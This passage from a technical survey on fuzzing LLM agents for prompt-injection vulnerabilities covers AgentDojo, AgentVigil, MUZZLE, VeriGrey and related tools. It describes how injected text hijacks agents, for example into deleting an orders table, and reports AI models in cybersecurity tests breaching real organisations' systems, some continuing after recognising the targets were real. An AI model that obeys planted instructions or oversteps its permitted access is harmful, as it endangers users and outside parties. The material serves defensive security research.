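A mock tool has the same name, description and arguments as the real one but works on invented data. A mock `send_mail` might add the message to a list, which the oracle then inspects. AgentDojo, the benchmark that supplied *VeriGrey*'s 97 user tasks, uses mocks to simulate an office workspace, a messaging service, a travel agency and a bank. Mocks are fast and easy to reset, but their data is usually tidier than a real inbox, and they may never return the odd errors that cause agents to make mistakes. They also remove the real tool's code from the test. If a mock `run_script` doesn't execute scripts, the tester can't discover that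 a downloaded script copies files to an outside server.

A recording of an earlier run can serve the same purpose. The tester returns the old result whenever the agent repeats a call. This works until the agent makes a call that isn't in the recording, and fuzzing is designed to trigger new calls. Huo and colleagues note that developers still lack practical tools for replaying failures reliably.

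Zhang and colleagues ran Gemini CLI in a new container each time, an isolated environment with its own files and programs, and discarded it afterwards because the agent's command line can change its surroundings drastically. The real tool code runs in the container, so testers can still find its flaws. But the container lacks the user's old mail, logged-in accounts and half-finished projects unless the tester recreates them. Zhang and colleagues also allowed every action in advance, so no user could refuse a suspicious command. Their results may therefore overstate the danger to people who read each permission request, though they are a fair test for people who approve everything.

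A container doesn't necessarily block network access. If the tester blocks it, the agent's web tools stop working, but if it stays open, a run can affect other people's systems.

State resets restore mailboxes, files and memory from a saved copy before the next run. *MM-ToolSandBox* goes further by starting each repeat with a new environment, agent and simulated user. A tester can save the copy after several ordinary sessions so that it includes some of the history a real user would have. Resets work only for systems that the tester controls, so they cannot recall an email that has reached a real inbox.

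### Anthropic's disclosure of July 2026

Isolation can also fail without the testers noticing. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes how the company's models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The tests measured hacking skill and involved no fuzzing, but like a fuzzing campaign, they ran agents with powerful tools many times in a simulated environment.

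Each model's prompt described its environment as a simulation with no internet access. But a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that provided the environments, had left internet access open. The models initially treated the real systems they reached as part of the exercise. In the most serious case, a model gained access to several hundred rows of an organisation's production data.

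Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing 141,006 runs after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its own models had broken out of a test environment. Six of the runs, about one in 23,500, caused the incidents. Someone reading 1,000 random transcripts would have had about a 4% chance of seeing one of the six. The earliest incidents dated from April, and the two organisations that Anthropic had reached had not noticed anything.

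A tester also can't count on the agent to notice that a target is real and stop. Claude Opus 4.7 continued its attack in all four runs after recognising that the target was real. Claude Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet, then reasoned its way back to believing everything was simulated. An internal research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real, but it had already broken in. Anthropic cautions against drawing conclusions from three uncontrolled cases. It also considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, though it has an obvious interest in that judgement.

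Anthropic says checking every route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the logs during the runs would have helped reveal the problem sooner. It also thinks the models would probably have stayed offline if the prompt had clearly said which systems were out of bounds. Such a prompt is awkward for a fuzzer that tests whether an agent oversteps limits its user never spelled out. A network check avoids this problem. Before a campaign starts, a script inside the container can try every route the agent's tools could use to contact a server the tester owns. If any attempt gets through, the tester has found the gap without calling the model.

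## Fuzzing for prompt injection when only success or failure is visible

Once the test environment is isolated, a fuzzer for indirect prompt injection needs a place to insert its text and a way to tell whether the text worked. Someone testing another company's agent often learns only whether the attack succeeded, for example whether the stolen document arrived.

### Instructions and data in one stream

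Before each model call, an agent's harness joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and the tool results into a single text, which the model reads as one sequence of tokens. A marker in front of each part labels its origin, and Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) point out in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* that nothing else separates the parts. The model is trained to follow instructions, and it processes a sentence from a supplier's email with the same computation as a sentence from the user.

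Databases had a similar weakness. An attacker could type a command into a form field, and the database would execute it. Programmers solved the problem by sending the command and the contents of the field separately, so that the database never reads the contents as a command. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, observe that language models have no formal way to distinguish instructions from data. Developers can train a model to prioritize the user's words, but this only makes the model less likely to obey a planted instruction. A fuzzer therefore looks for wording that the model obeys often enough to matter.

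### AgentDojo's task pairs

AgentDojo gives a fuzzer places to insert injections and a check for whether each attack succeeded. Its four simulated environments contain 74 tools, and Debenedetti and colleagues pair every user task with every injection task in the same environment. The office workspace has 40 user tasks and six injection tasks, for 240 pairs. The other three environments bring the total to 629.

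The benchmark fills the simulated inboxes, drives and bank accounts with harmless data and leaves placeholders where an outsider could write, such as the body of an email. The tester's text replaces the placeholders before the agent starts the user task. When the agent stops, one function checks its answer and the state of the environment to see whether it completed the user task, and another checks whether the attacker's goal was achieved. For the office assistant, the injection task might be to forward the invoices to an outside address, and the second function would look for a message to that address in the sent mail.

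Each user task also comes with a list of the tool calls that solve it. The benchmark uses this list to put placeholders in data that the agent will read. A fuzzer can then use all its attempts to test different wording, whereas an attacker on the open web also has to guess which pages the agent will visit.

The checks are ordinary code. Debenedetti and colleagues decided against using a language model as the judge, because an injection that hijacks the agent might hijack the judge too. A judge can also be wrong without being hijacked. Hofer and colleagues had GPT-5-mini rate attacks on AgentDojo and compared its verdicts with the state checks. It recognised every successful attack, but when the target was GPT-5, only 29% of the attacks it marked as successful had worked. The judge saw only the agent's first response, so it had to predict the outcome. State checks can miss partial progress.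 If the agent sets out to forward the invoices but gives up halfway, the sent mail looks the same as if it had ignored the injection.

In the original 2024 tests, models solved fewer than 66% of the user tasks even without an attack, and attacks succeeded on fewer than 25% of the pairs against the best-performing agents. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, probably because weaker ones often failed at the attacker's task even when they tried it. This is no longer always true, since Hofer and colleagues found GPT-5 far more resistant than the small open model Qwen3-4B.

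*StepGuard* (2026), which trains models to check an agent's tool calls, still uses AgentDojo, along with a newer benchmark, AgentDyn. AgentDyn's tasks are longer, and some of the third-party instructions in them are helpful, so an oracle for these tasks can't treat every outside instruction the agent follows as a failure.

### How AgentVigil searches

Wang and colleagues released AgentVigil in May 2025, originally as AgentFuzzer. They assume an attacker who can use the agent as any customer can and can change some outside content, such as a product review or a calendar entry. The attacker's only feedback is whether the attack worked, which they can learn, for example, by checking the inbox meant to receive the stolen data.

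To give the fuzzer early successes to build on, Wang and colleagues collected templates from earlier research, the internet and their own ideas. Each template has blanks for details such as the user's task and the attacker's goal, so the fuzzer can try it on every task pair and search for wording that works in general, not just in one inbox.

GPT-4o-mini alters the templates with the same five mutators that *PROMPTFUZZ* used on chat models, none of which is specific to agents. The method for choosing seeds was not new either. *Isolated but Exposed* (2026) describes LLM-Fuzzer, a jailbreak fuzzer with similar mutators and the same kind of selection rule.

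One run yields only success or failure, but a prompt tried on many task pairs yields a rate. AgentVigil adds a bonus for pairs that no earlier prompt had broken:

score = successes / pairs tried + a × (newly broken pairs / pairs tried)

The constant a sets the size of the bonus. Suppose a is 1 and the fuzzer tries two prompts on 40 pairs each. The first succeeds on 14 pairs, all of which earlier prompts had already broken, so it scores 14/40 = 0.35. The second succeeds on only 12, but four of them are new, so it scores 12/40 + 4/40 = 0.40 and ranks higher. The bonus favors prompts that break new pairs, somewhat as AFL favors inputs that reach new branches. But AgentVigil calculates each seed's score only once, so an early seed keeps its bonus for a pair even if every later prompt also breaks it.

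The fuzzer then has to decide which seed to alter next. If it always took the highest score, it would keep rewriting one prompt and neglect others with more room for improvement. AgentVigil uses UCB1, a rule for problems like that of a gambler who faces several slot machines with unknown payouts. The rule adds an allowance to each option's known value, and the allowance shrinks as the gambler tries that option more often:

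priority = score + c × √( ln(N + 1) / v )

Here v is the number of visits to this seed, N is the total number of visits to all seeds, and c controls how much the fuzzer explores. In AgentVigil, the first term is the seed's fixed score, whereas the usual form of the rule uses the average reward so far. AgentVigil counts a visit to a seed each time the fuzzer adds a new prompt descended from it.

With c = 1 and N = 20, a seed with a score of 0.60 and ten visits has a priority of 0.60 + √(3.04/10) = 1.15. A seed with a score of 0.45 and two visits has a priority of 0.45 + √(3.04/2) = 1.68, so the fuzzer picks it despite its lower score. If the fuzzer keeps picking the second seed and nothing else changes, the first seed has the higher priority after five more visits, at 1.17 compared with 1.13.

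AgentVigil also adds a small constant to the formula, presumably because v can be zero. If new seeds start at zero, their allowance is enormous, and the fuzzer will alter every new seed before it returns to an old one. It would choose among the new seeds by score alone, because their allowances are equal. Wang and colleagues generated only 30 new prompts in their AgentDojo campaign, so the fuzzer may seldom have had to weigh scores against visits.

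### Seeds, search and transfer

For the AgentDojo campaign, Wang and colleagues set aside 142 task pairs for fuzzing and 173 for testing the results. The agent ran on OpenAI's o3-mini. In each of ten rounds, the fuzzer wrote three prompts and tried each one on a random quarter of the tasks. They also ran a campaign on VWA-adv, a benchmark for agents that use websites through text and images. That campaign used 99 tasks, ten new prompts per round and an agent based on GPT-4o. Both models are several generations old. The percentages below are the shares of fuzzing tasks on which the prompts succeeded.

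| Benchmark and model | Handcrafted prompts | Starting seeds | After fuzzing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AgentDojo, o3-mini | 38% | 63% | 71% |
| VWA-adv, GPT-4o | 36% | 54% | 70% |

Most of the improvement came from the seeds. On AgentDojo, they added 25 of the 33 percentage points, and fuzzing added the other eight, or about eleven task pairs. On VWA-adv, the seeds added 18 points and fuzzing added 16. The 70% on VWA-adv counts every task that any prompt broke during the campaign. The five best prompts together broke 60%.

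Some of the increase may also be luck. A running total of broken tasks can't fall, and each new prompt is another chance to break a task that earlier prompts didn't, even if the wording is no better. Scores from a quarter of the tasks are also noisy. If a quarter means about 35 pairs, the measured success rate would typically differ from a true rate of 50% by about eight points through chance alone.

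When Wang and colleagues chose seeds at random, without the score or UCB1, the fuzzer improved much more slowly, so feedback helped. They removed both at once, so we can't tell which of the two mattered. When they started from AgentDojo's handcrafted prompts, progress stopped after about four rounds, so the search didn't make up for weaker seeds.

The prompts also worked on tasks that the fuzzer had not seen, but they did not always carry over to other models or past defences:

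| Where the prompts were used | Handcrafted prompts | AgentVigil |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AgentDojo, o3-mini, unseen tasks | 34% | 65% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 22% | 22% |
| AgentDojo, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12% | 3% |
| AgentDojo, o3-mini with an injection detector | 13% | 25% |
| AgentDojo, o3-mini with the user's request repeated after each tool call | 21% | 12% |
| VWA-adv, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 49% | 67% |
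| VWA-adv, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 47% | 31% |

For AgentVigil, these figures count a task as broken if any selected prompt succeeded. Wang and colleagues examined the Claude results by hand and suspected that simpler prompts worked better on that model. The baseline also depends on the exact version of the target. On a later release of o3-mini, the handcrafted prompts broke about half of the fuzzing tasks, while AgentVigil broke just over 70%.

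Wang and colleagues tuned the prompts against o3-mini and then reused them on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the 3% does not show that Claude could withstand fuzzing. The defences were also switched off during the search. A campaign run against Claude, or with the defences on, would have kept different seeds. A developer who changes the model or adds a defence should run the campaign again, because replaying old findings will probably make the new setup look safer than it is.

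### More informative feedback

A tester can get more than one bit out of a run by having another model score how close the attack came. Hofer and colleagues did this with TAP, a search method they adapted from jailbreaking. An attacker model writes several candidate texts, the agent reads each one, and a judge model scores the agent's response from 1 to 10. The search keeps the best candidates and branches from them. The attacker model also receives the agent's reply and any tool calls the injection triggered, so TAP gets considerably more feedback than AgentVigil.

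Hofer and colleagues tested TAP on 80 AgentDojo task pairs, with four independent searches and six runs of each resulting text. Against Qwen3-4B, 45% of the runs succeeded. Against GPT-5, just under 5% did, whether TAP tailored the text to one task pair or looked for wording that would work on many. But the general wording succeeded against GPT-5 at least once in four attempts on 30% of the pairs, about twice as many as the tailored texts. The 30% figure matters more to an attacker who can try repeatedly. The general wording never worked against GPT-5 on the travel tasks, which had been held back from the search.

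They also tried GCG, a white-box method that uses gradients computed from the model's weights to choose tokens. It succeeded in only 23% to 24% of runs on Qwen3-4B, and choosing replacement tokens at random worked about as well as following the gradient. At this budget, access to the weights helped less than having a capable model write readable text.

The choice of that model matters more than Wang and colleagues assumed when they considered small models sufficient for their mutators. When Hofer and colleagues replaced GPT-5 with GPT-5-mini as the attacker, the general wording's success rate on Qwen3-4B fell from 45% to 11%. The two tools aren't directly comparable, because a TAP attacker has to invent an attack while an AgentVigil mutator only rewrites one. But AgentVigil's modest gains from fuzzing may partly reflect a weak mutator. Other researchers had trouble checking this at first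 because AgentVigil's code was not public, so Zhang and colleagues had to write their own black-box baseline for *VeriGrey*.

### A fuzzer inside the browser

Web agents are harder to test because an attacker can write in many places and the agent may never read most of them. Cohen (2025), in *In-Browser LLM-Guided Fuzzing for Real-Time Prompt Injection Testing in Agentic AI Browsers*, avoids this problem by generating the whole page. The fuzzer opens each page in a fresh browser tab and asks the assistant to process it, for instance by summarizing it. The page contains planted instructions and a link that a person would not see. If the assistant clicks the link, a script records a success.

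The fuzzer starts from 248 page templates and has a language model rewrite them. In 30% of the rounds it picks a template at random, and in the rest it builds on what has worked before. The rewriting model receives the last five results, including the assistant's replies, its changes to the page and its network requests. Even a failure can be informative, because an assistant that replies that it can't find the link has evidently understood the planted instruction and tried to follow it.

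Cohen reports no false positives, since no user asked for the click. But to be sure the planted text caused the click, a tester would also have to load the same page without that text. The oracle also misses attacks that need no click, such as those that make the agent repeat a false claim in its summary to the user.

According to the abstract, commercial AI browsers and extensions failed in 58% to 74% of cases by the tenth round. In the body of the paper, however, Cohen calls the table behind these figures illustrative and projected, and describes the test agent as an in-house simulation. A comparison of three attack-writing models, with success rates of 5%, 8% and 15%, is also example data. Cohen's formula for the trend doesn't match the table either. It gives 90% at round ten, which is higher than the table's figure for any of the six products. Testers can reuse the design, but they should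 not cite these numbers as evidence about real browsers.

### MUZZLE

Syros, Kerschbaumer and colleagues (2026), in *MUZZLE*, search for the place as well as the wording. They criticise AgentVigil for improving only the text while the benchmark fixes where it goes. MUZZLE instead watches what the agent looks at:

1. The agent carries out the user task without an attack, while a proxy records its exchanges with the model. A language model ranks the parts of the pages that the agent encountered by how visible they were, who can write there and how much text fits.
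2. The agent carries out the attacker's goal as if it were an ordinary task, which shows MUZZLE the necessary steps.
3. MUZZLE puts a dummy string in the highest-ranked place and runs the user task again to find the first request in which the string reaches the model.
4. It replaces the string in that one request with candidate texts and sends each version straight to the model, until the model's next step departs from the user task.
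5. The chosen text goes into the page for a complete run. A judge model then decides whether the agent ignored it, adopted the attacker's goal without finishing, or finished.

MUZZLE rewrites the text if it reached the model without effect, and tries the next place on its list if the text never reached the model. AgentVigil can't tell these two failures apart, so it may keep rewriting a good text that never reached the model. Syros and colleagues call their attacker black-box because intercepting a locally installed agent's traffic requires no access to its code. By the definitions used here, though, MUZZLE is a grey-box tester because it reads the trace.

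Step 4 saves time by testing a text with one model call instead of a complete run. In a typical successful case, the process took about 15 minutes. Running the agent and resetting the websites took 71% of that time, and optimising the text took 14%.

Syros and colleagues tested MUZZLE in a sandbox with a code-hosting site, a forum, a marketplace and a database tool. They ran it five times on each of 20 combinations of agent, model, site and goal, and it succeeded at least once in 19 of them. They report 44 distinct attacks, but their tables add up to 44 successful runs out of 100, and several of those runs pursued the same goal on the same site. A person confirmed every success, which reduces the risk of relying on a judge model.

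The most detailed results are for the BrowserUse agent with GPT-4o. The agent adopted the attacker's goal in 43 of its 55 runs but achieved it in only 18. An oracle that reports only success or failure would have treated the other 25 the same as runs in which the attack had no effect. In two of the 18, the user had asked only about an item for sale, but text in a marketplace listing led the agent to log in to the separate database tool and delete a table of orders.

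Feedback helped MUZZLE more than fuzzing rounds helped AgentVigil on AgentDojo. Nine of MUZZLE's 18 successes came on the first attempt, and the other nine came only after it had revised or moved the injected text. Syros and colleagues also turned this revision off and, for a single goal, compared ways of choosing where to put the text and how to word it. Only MUZZLE's ranking combined with its optimised text worked, in two of five runs. When they always put the text in the title of a bug report, every text was too long for the field.

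Syros and colleagues also compared MUZZLE with the fixed templates of WASP, an earlier benchmark for web agents. MUZZLE's texts succeeded in 26 of 30 runs and WASP's in six. This comparison favours MUZZLE, because they chose goals for which it had already found a working attack. Its 87% success rate therefore measures how reliably a known attack works again, not how often MUZZLE finds one.

The agent's design also affected the outcome. On the code-hosting site, Agent-E completed the attacker's goal in seven of 15 runs and BrowserUse in three, both with GPT-4o. Agent-E has one component that plans and another that operates the browser. The planner receives only the success or failure of each step, so it can't detect that the other component has started following the attacker's instructions. BrowserUse plans and acts in a single loop, and it sometimes returned to the user's task halfway through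 an attack.

None of the agents had a dedicated defence against injection, and their models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-VL-32B) were no longer the strongest available in 2026. Syros and colleagues did test nine detectors on recorded pages that contained MUZZLE's texts. DataSentinel detected 32% of them and raised a false alarm on 5.5% of clean pages. Another detected 90% but also flagged 98% of the clean pages.

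*Conartist* (2026) uses an adapted MUZZLE as a baseline for agents that operate a whole computer. The adapted version keeps the initial run without an attack, the ranking of injection points and the revision after failures. Each new scenario needed its own success checks because the original ones were written for particular websites.

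## Fuzzing for prompt injection guided by the agent's tool calls

MUZZLE reads the agent's trace mainly to find a good place for the injected text. *VeriGrey* (Zhang et al., March 2026) uses the trace to decide which texts to keep and how often to alter them. The tester has to add a little code to the agent, so VeriGrey suits the agent's developer or anyone testing an open-source agent.

### How *VeriGrey* uses the trace

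*VeriGrey* records the trace by wrapping each tool in a small logging function. When the model calls `search_files`, the wrapper logs the tool's name and arguments, runs the real tool and returns its result unchanged. In Python this takes one extra line per tool, and many agent frameworks already mark where that line belongs.

Each campaign covers one user task and all the injection tasks in the same environment:

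1. The fuzzer makes one seed for each injection task by putting the attacker's goal into a standard template. It runs the agent on every seed and stores the sequences of tool calls in a database.
2. It picks a seed and decides how many new texts to make from it.
3. A language model, acting as the mutator, rewrites the seed.
4. The agent works on the user task with the new text in place, while the wrappers record its calls.
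5. If the agent achieves the attacker's goal, the fuzzer saves the text as a finding. If it doesn't, but the sequence of calls is new, the text becomes a seed. The fuzzer discards everything else.

Steps 2 to 5 repeat until the agent has carried out every injection task or the budget runs out.

The mutator connects the injection task to the user task. It also receives the tool calls that the old text triggered, so the trace influences the rewriting as well as the choice of seeds.

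A seed's energy is the number of new texts the fuzzer makes from it, up to three, based on what was new in its trace. The fuzzer makes one text if the whole sequence of tool calls was new, one if the trace contained a new transition (two consecutive calls that no earlier run had made in that order), and one if the agent called a tool for the first time in the campaign. These conditions overlap heavily, because a new transition always makes the sequence new, and a new tool almost always brings a new transition.

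### Three runs of the office assistant

Suppose the injection task is to forward this week's invoices to an outside address. The database holds one sequence so far, from a run in which the assistant calculated the sum without a script: `read_mail`, `search_files`, `send_mail`. The fuzzer now tries three altered invoices in turn, and none of them makes the assistant email the outside address.

| Invoice | Tool calls | New tool | New transition | New texts allotted |
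| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | `read_mail`, `search_files`, `search_files`, `send_mail` | None | `search_files` to `search_files` | 2 |
| B | `read_mail`, `search_files`, `run_script`, `send_mail` | `run_script` | `search_files` to `run_script`, and `run_script` to `send_mail` | 3 |
| C | `read_mail`, `search_files`, `search_files`, `run_script`, `send_mail` | None | None | 1 |

All three sequences are new, so all three invoices become seeds. Invoice B has two new transitions, but they count only once.

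Invoice B gets the most attention, although the script may have only added up three numbers. Invoice A could be the better lead if the second search was for documents the attacker wants. The tool names don't show what the script did or what the search was for.

The fuzzer can also discard an injection that almost succeeds. Suppose another invoice led the assistant to mail the total to the outsider instead of the accountant. The tool names would match a sequence already in the database, and the oracle would not report success because the invoices had not been sent, so the fuzzer would discard the text.

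Comparing the arguments as well would catch this case, and Zhang and colleagues do define a call's label as its name and arguments together. But if that definition is applied literally, an email with one changed word would make a new sequence, and the fuzzer would keep almost every input. A tester who copies the method would probably do best to compare only a few arguments, such as the recipient's domain or a file's folder.

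A small agent also runs out of new behaviour quickly. Four tools allow only 16 transitions, and once all of them have occurred, the fuzzer generates only one new text for each new sequence. *FLARE* (2026) describes a coverage-guided fuzzer for multi-agent systems that had a related problem. On one of its coverage measures, it did no better than simpler fuzzers. Its developers attribute this to many current agents being so simple that ordinary runs already cover their basic behaviour.

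### Results on AgentDojo

On AgentDojo, Zhang and colleagues ran 97 campaigns per model with *VeriGrey* and another 97 with a black-box fuzzer, with at most 100 agent runs per campaign. Each percentage is the share of injection tasks that the agent carried out at least once during a campaign, averaged over the campaigns.

| Model behind the agent | Black-box fuzzer | *VeriGrey* | Difference in points |
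| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 37.7% | 70.7% | 33.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.8% | 47.4% | 10.6 |
| Qwen-3 235B | 67.6% | 81.7% | 14.1 |

An injection task counts as achieved if the agent carried it out in even one run, so the figures are well above the chance that any single injected text works.

*VeriGrey* did at least as well as the black-box fuzzer in all four of AgentDojo's environments. With GPT-4.1 in the office workspace, the share was 48.2% for VeriGrey and 16.1% for the black-box fuzzer. With Qwen-3 in the messaging environment, both fuzzers reached 100%, so that result does not show which is better.

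The two fuzzers differ in their mutators as well as in their feedback. To see which mattered more, Zhang and colleagues removed each from *VeriGrey* in turn, using GPT-4.1. Together with the main results, this gives four combinations:

| Mutator | Without tool-call feedback | With tool-call feedback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General rewriting | 37.7% | 44.0% |
| Ties the injection task to the user task | 59.6% | 70.7% |

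Removing the feedback cost 11.1 points. Removing the task-linking mutator cost 25.8 points by the paper's count, although the two totals it prints are 26.7 points apart. (The top row is approximate, because the black-box fuzzer may not give its rewriting model quite the same instructions as the reduced *VeriGrey* does.)

The version of *VeriGrey* without feedback reached 59.6%, two-thirds of the way from the black-box fuzzer's result to the full version's, so most of the improvement came from the mutator. Zhang and colleagues describe the version without feedback as using nothing from the tool calls, so a tester who sees only outcomes could also run it, given a good guess at the user's request.

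Feedback mattered much more on the injection tasks that AgentDojo classes as hard, which need more steps or involve more sensitive actions. Removing it cut success on these tasks from 43.3% to 21.6%, a drop of 21.7 percentage points, compared with 9.0 on easy tasks and 9.9 on medium ones. Zhang and colleagues explain that a fuzzer that rewards new calls tends to favour the long sequences that hard tasks usually need.

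But feedback helped little on hard tasks without the task-linking mutator. The black-box fuzzer succeeded on 11.3% of them, and *VeriGrey* with feedback but no task-linking succeeded on 13.4%. This may be because the agent mostly ignored the injected text, so its trace showed only ordinary variation in how it did the user's task, and the fuzzer had nothing useful to select. Once the agent starts trying to carry out the attacker's goal, new tool calls are more likely to be steps toward it.

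The 11.1 points combine the effects of using the trace to choose seeds and using it to inform the mutator. Testing a version that gives the mutator each trace but picks seeds at random would show how much *VeriGrey* gains from its database of sequences.

### Defences and what they cost

Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with four defences on 31 of the user tasks, chosen at random. The agent again used GPT-4.1. The fuzzers searched with each defence switched on.

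- Repeating the request means that the agent's code adds the user's original request again after every tool result.
- Delimiters mark the start and end of each tool result, and the model has orders to ignore instructions between them.
- The detector is a small classifier that reads each tool result and stops the agent if it suspects an injection.
- With the tool filter, the model lists the tools that the user task needs before the agent starts, and the code blocks all the others.

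| Defence | User tasks completed without an attack | Injection tasks achieved, *VeriGrey* | Injection tasks achieved, black-box | User tasks completed under attack by *VeriGrey* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 85.0% | 69.7% | 41.2% | 42.2% |
| Repeating the request | 86.5% | 65.2% | 17.4% | 54.4% |
| Delimiters | 81.0% | 67.6% | 36.4% | 45.6% |
| Detector | 50.4% | 21.6% | 5.2% | 19.8% |
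| Tool filter | 81.7% | 17.4% | 12.8% | 48.8% |

The tool filter did best against *VeriGrey* and reduced the agent's usefulness without an attack by only 3.3 points. The detector let slightly more injections through and stopped the agent so often that it completed only about half of the user tasks.

In tests with the black-box fuzzer, repeating the request seemed to cut injection success by more than half, from 41.2% to 17.4%, with no loss of usefulness. The same defence cut injection success by only 4.5 percentage points against *VeriGrey*, so a developer who had used only the black-box fuzzer would have thought it more effective.

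The filter also cut *VeriGrey*'s lead over the black-box fuzzer from 28.5 points to 4.6. A likely reason is that *VeriGrey* has few new tools left to discover once the code blocks everything outside the list. The filter still can't stop attacks that use only the listed tools. The office assistant's list for the invoice task has to include `send_mail`, so preventing it from forwarding the invoices to a stranger would require a separate rule about recipients.

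### Gemini CLI and OpenClaw

Zhang and colleagues tested ten attacker goals on Gemini CLI, all with the same bug-fixing task. *VeriGrey* achieved nine and the black-box fuzzer achieved six. With a tool filter, the counts fell to five and three.

The fuzzers differed on only three goals, all of which *VeriGrey* achieved and the black-box fuzzer missed. If the two were equally good, chance alone would produce this result one time in eight. The black-box fuzzer also achieved one goal with the filter on that it had missed with the filter off. The filter is unlikely to have made the attack easier, so this difference probably reflects random variation between campaigns.

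The other case study used OpenClaw, a personal assistant that users extend with skills. Zhang and colleagues started from 74 skills that security scanners had flagged and picked ten whose malicious effect would be visible in the trace. Before mutation, one of the ten succeeded with each of the three models tested. After mutation, with up to 20 runs per skill, all ten succeeded with Kimi-K2.5, nine with Claude Opus 4.6 and eight with GPT-5.2.

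Two of those models are much newer than the ones in the AgentDojo test, so the approach doesn't depend on old models. However, the counts are weak evidence of how much tool-call feedback helps, because Zhang and colleagues ran no black-box fuzzer on OpenClaw. Part of the increase may also come from the number of attempts, so running each original skill 20 times too would give a fairer baseline.

### Weak points of the comparison

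The black-box fuzzer in these tests was a simpler substitute for AgentVigil that Zhang and colleagues wrote themselves. It keeps every text it generates, alters each one once and does not score seeds. It starts from the same standard template as *VeriGrey*, whereas AgentVigil starts from a collection of stronger prompts.

Giving both fuzzers the same seeds was a reasonable way to isolate the effect of *VeriGrey*'s two additions, but the comparison doesn't show that *VeriGrey* would beat AgentVigil. *IterInject* (2026) describes another method that refines injections from feedback, and does compare it with AgentVigil on AgentDojo. The method had a higher success rate than AgentVigil on three of four models but a slightly lower one on GLM, at 17.5% against 18.2%.

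Each AgentDojo campaign also used one model both to run the agent and to rewrite the injections for *VeriGrey*, so changing from GPT-4.1 to Gemini 2.5 Flash changed both the target and the attacker. The lower figure for Gemini could mean that it resists injections better or that it writes weaker ones. Running every attacker against every target would separate the two effects, but with three models it would take three times as many campaigns.

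By autumn 2026, all three models in the AgentDojo test were also several generations old, and no independent team appears to have published a replication.

### Other ways to guide the search

Novelty is an easy signal to use because the tester doesn't have to know what a successful attack looks like. It can also guide fuzzing of other parts of an agent. *When Correct Memory Goes Wrong* (2026), which covers fuzzing an agent's long-term memory, includes a baseline search whose only criterion for keeping an input is whether it reaches new memory entries.

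A tester who does know what a successful attack looks like can measure progress toward it. *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems* (Zhu and Yang, 2026) describes TrajRed, a tool that takes a reference list of the tool calls that would accomplish the attacker's goal and measures how far along the list each run got. For the office assistant, the list might be a search for the invoices followed by a mail to the outsider. A text that led to the search but not the mail would get partial credit, and a script that only added numbers would get none.

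TrajRed uses these measurements to train the model that writes the injections. In AgentDojo's messaging environment, its attack success rate was 77.1%, compared with 58.3% for the best of the other automatic methods. *VeriGrey* reached 100% there with GPT-4.1, but that figure counts any success within a campaign of up to 100 runs, while Zhu and Yang assume an attacker who can place the text only once. Because their signal depends on the reference list, partial progress toward the same goal by another route might earn nothing, although the final check would still register a success if the agent reached the goal.

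Distance to a dangerous operation is a further option when the tester has the agent's source code. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?*, use it in TrustProbe, a fuzzer for malicious skills. (They are a different team from the one behind AgentVigil.) With its default weights, TrustProbe ranks seeds by this score:

score = task match + 10 / (1 + d) − earlier selections

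For the task match, a language model rates from 0 to 10 how well the skill and its trace fit the part of the agent under test. The distance d is the number of function calls between the dangerous operation and the nearest point the run reached. The last term counts how often the fuzzer has picked this seed and this route through the code.

For example, suppose two seeds aim at the same operation by different routes. The first has a task match of 8 but stopped four calls short, so it scores 8 + 10/5 = 10. The second has a task match of 6 but stopped one call short, so it scores 6 + 10/2 = 11, and TrustProbe picks it. If the new version does no better, the penalty rises by one for the seed and one for the route. The second seed's score then drops to 9, and TrustProbe picks the first seed next. *VeriGrey* has no comparable way to measure which of two new sequences came closer to causing harm.

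TrustProbe found 104 vulnerabilities in 11 open-source agents. Its starting seeds exposed 75 of them, and mutation exposed the other 29. When Wang and colleagues picked seeds at random instead of by score, mutation found only nine (31.0% as many), which would still have brought the total to 84. As with AgentVigil, good starting inputs contributed more than the search did.

These signals all reward what the agent does, and none ensures that the attacks differ. A single trick could make an agent produce dozens of new tool sequences. *VeriGrey* may be especially likely to generate similar attacks, since its mutator always takes the same general approach.

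In *AutoPI*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) argue that testers should report how many kinds of injection worked as well as how often attacks succeeded. They cite results from ASPIRE, another automated attacker. When ASPIRE only refined attacks that had already worked, it succeeded 45.5% of the time and found 24 distinct vulnerabilities. When it only explored, it succeeded 40.0% of the time but found 81 vulnerabilities. The larger set would be more useful to a developer who wants to fix weaknesses or train a model to resist injections.

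AutoPI works through a published list of 34 injection techniques and refines the attempts that fail. Against Qwen3.6-35B on AgentDojo, it found at least one working injection for more than 90% of the techniques, while no other attacker tested exceeded 65%. Some of that advantage comes from the scoring, because Damianakis and Psounis grade every attacker on the list that AutoPI searches. The comparison did not include *VeriGrey*.

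*T-MAP* (2026) keeps its attacks varied in another way, by sorting prompts into a grid and saving the most successful one in each cell, along with its trace. A strong prompt can replace only the one saved in its own cell, so weaker prompts of other kinds stay in the grid and can still improve.

The best signal is hard to identify because the tools differ in their targets, models, mutators and budgets. They also measure effort in different units. Wu and colleagues, whose ChainFuzzer steers agents along planned chains of tool calls, report about three vulnerabilities per million tokens, whereas *VeriGrey*'s budget is a number of agent runs. A controlled test would put each signal into the same fuzzer, with the same seeds, mutator and number of tokens.

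A shared benchmark for testing tools would be a start. *GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides ten open-source agent applications with 46 attack scenarios. Each scenario limits what the attacker may touch and has its own check for success, so an attack doesn't count as successful just because the testing tool reports it. GreyZone also records failed deliveries and timeouts separately, since an attack that never reached the agent isn't evidence that the agent can resist it.

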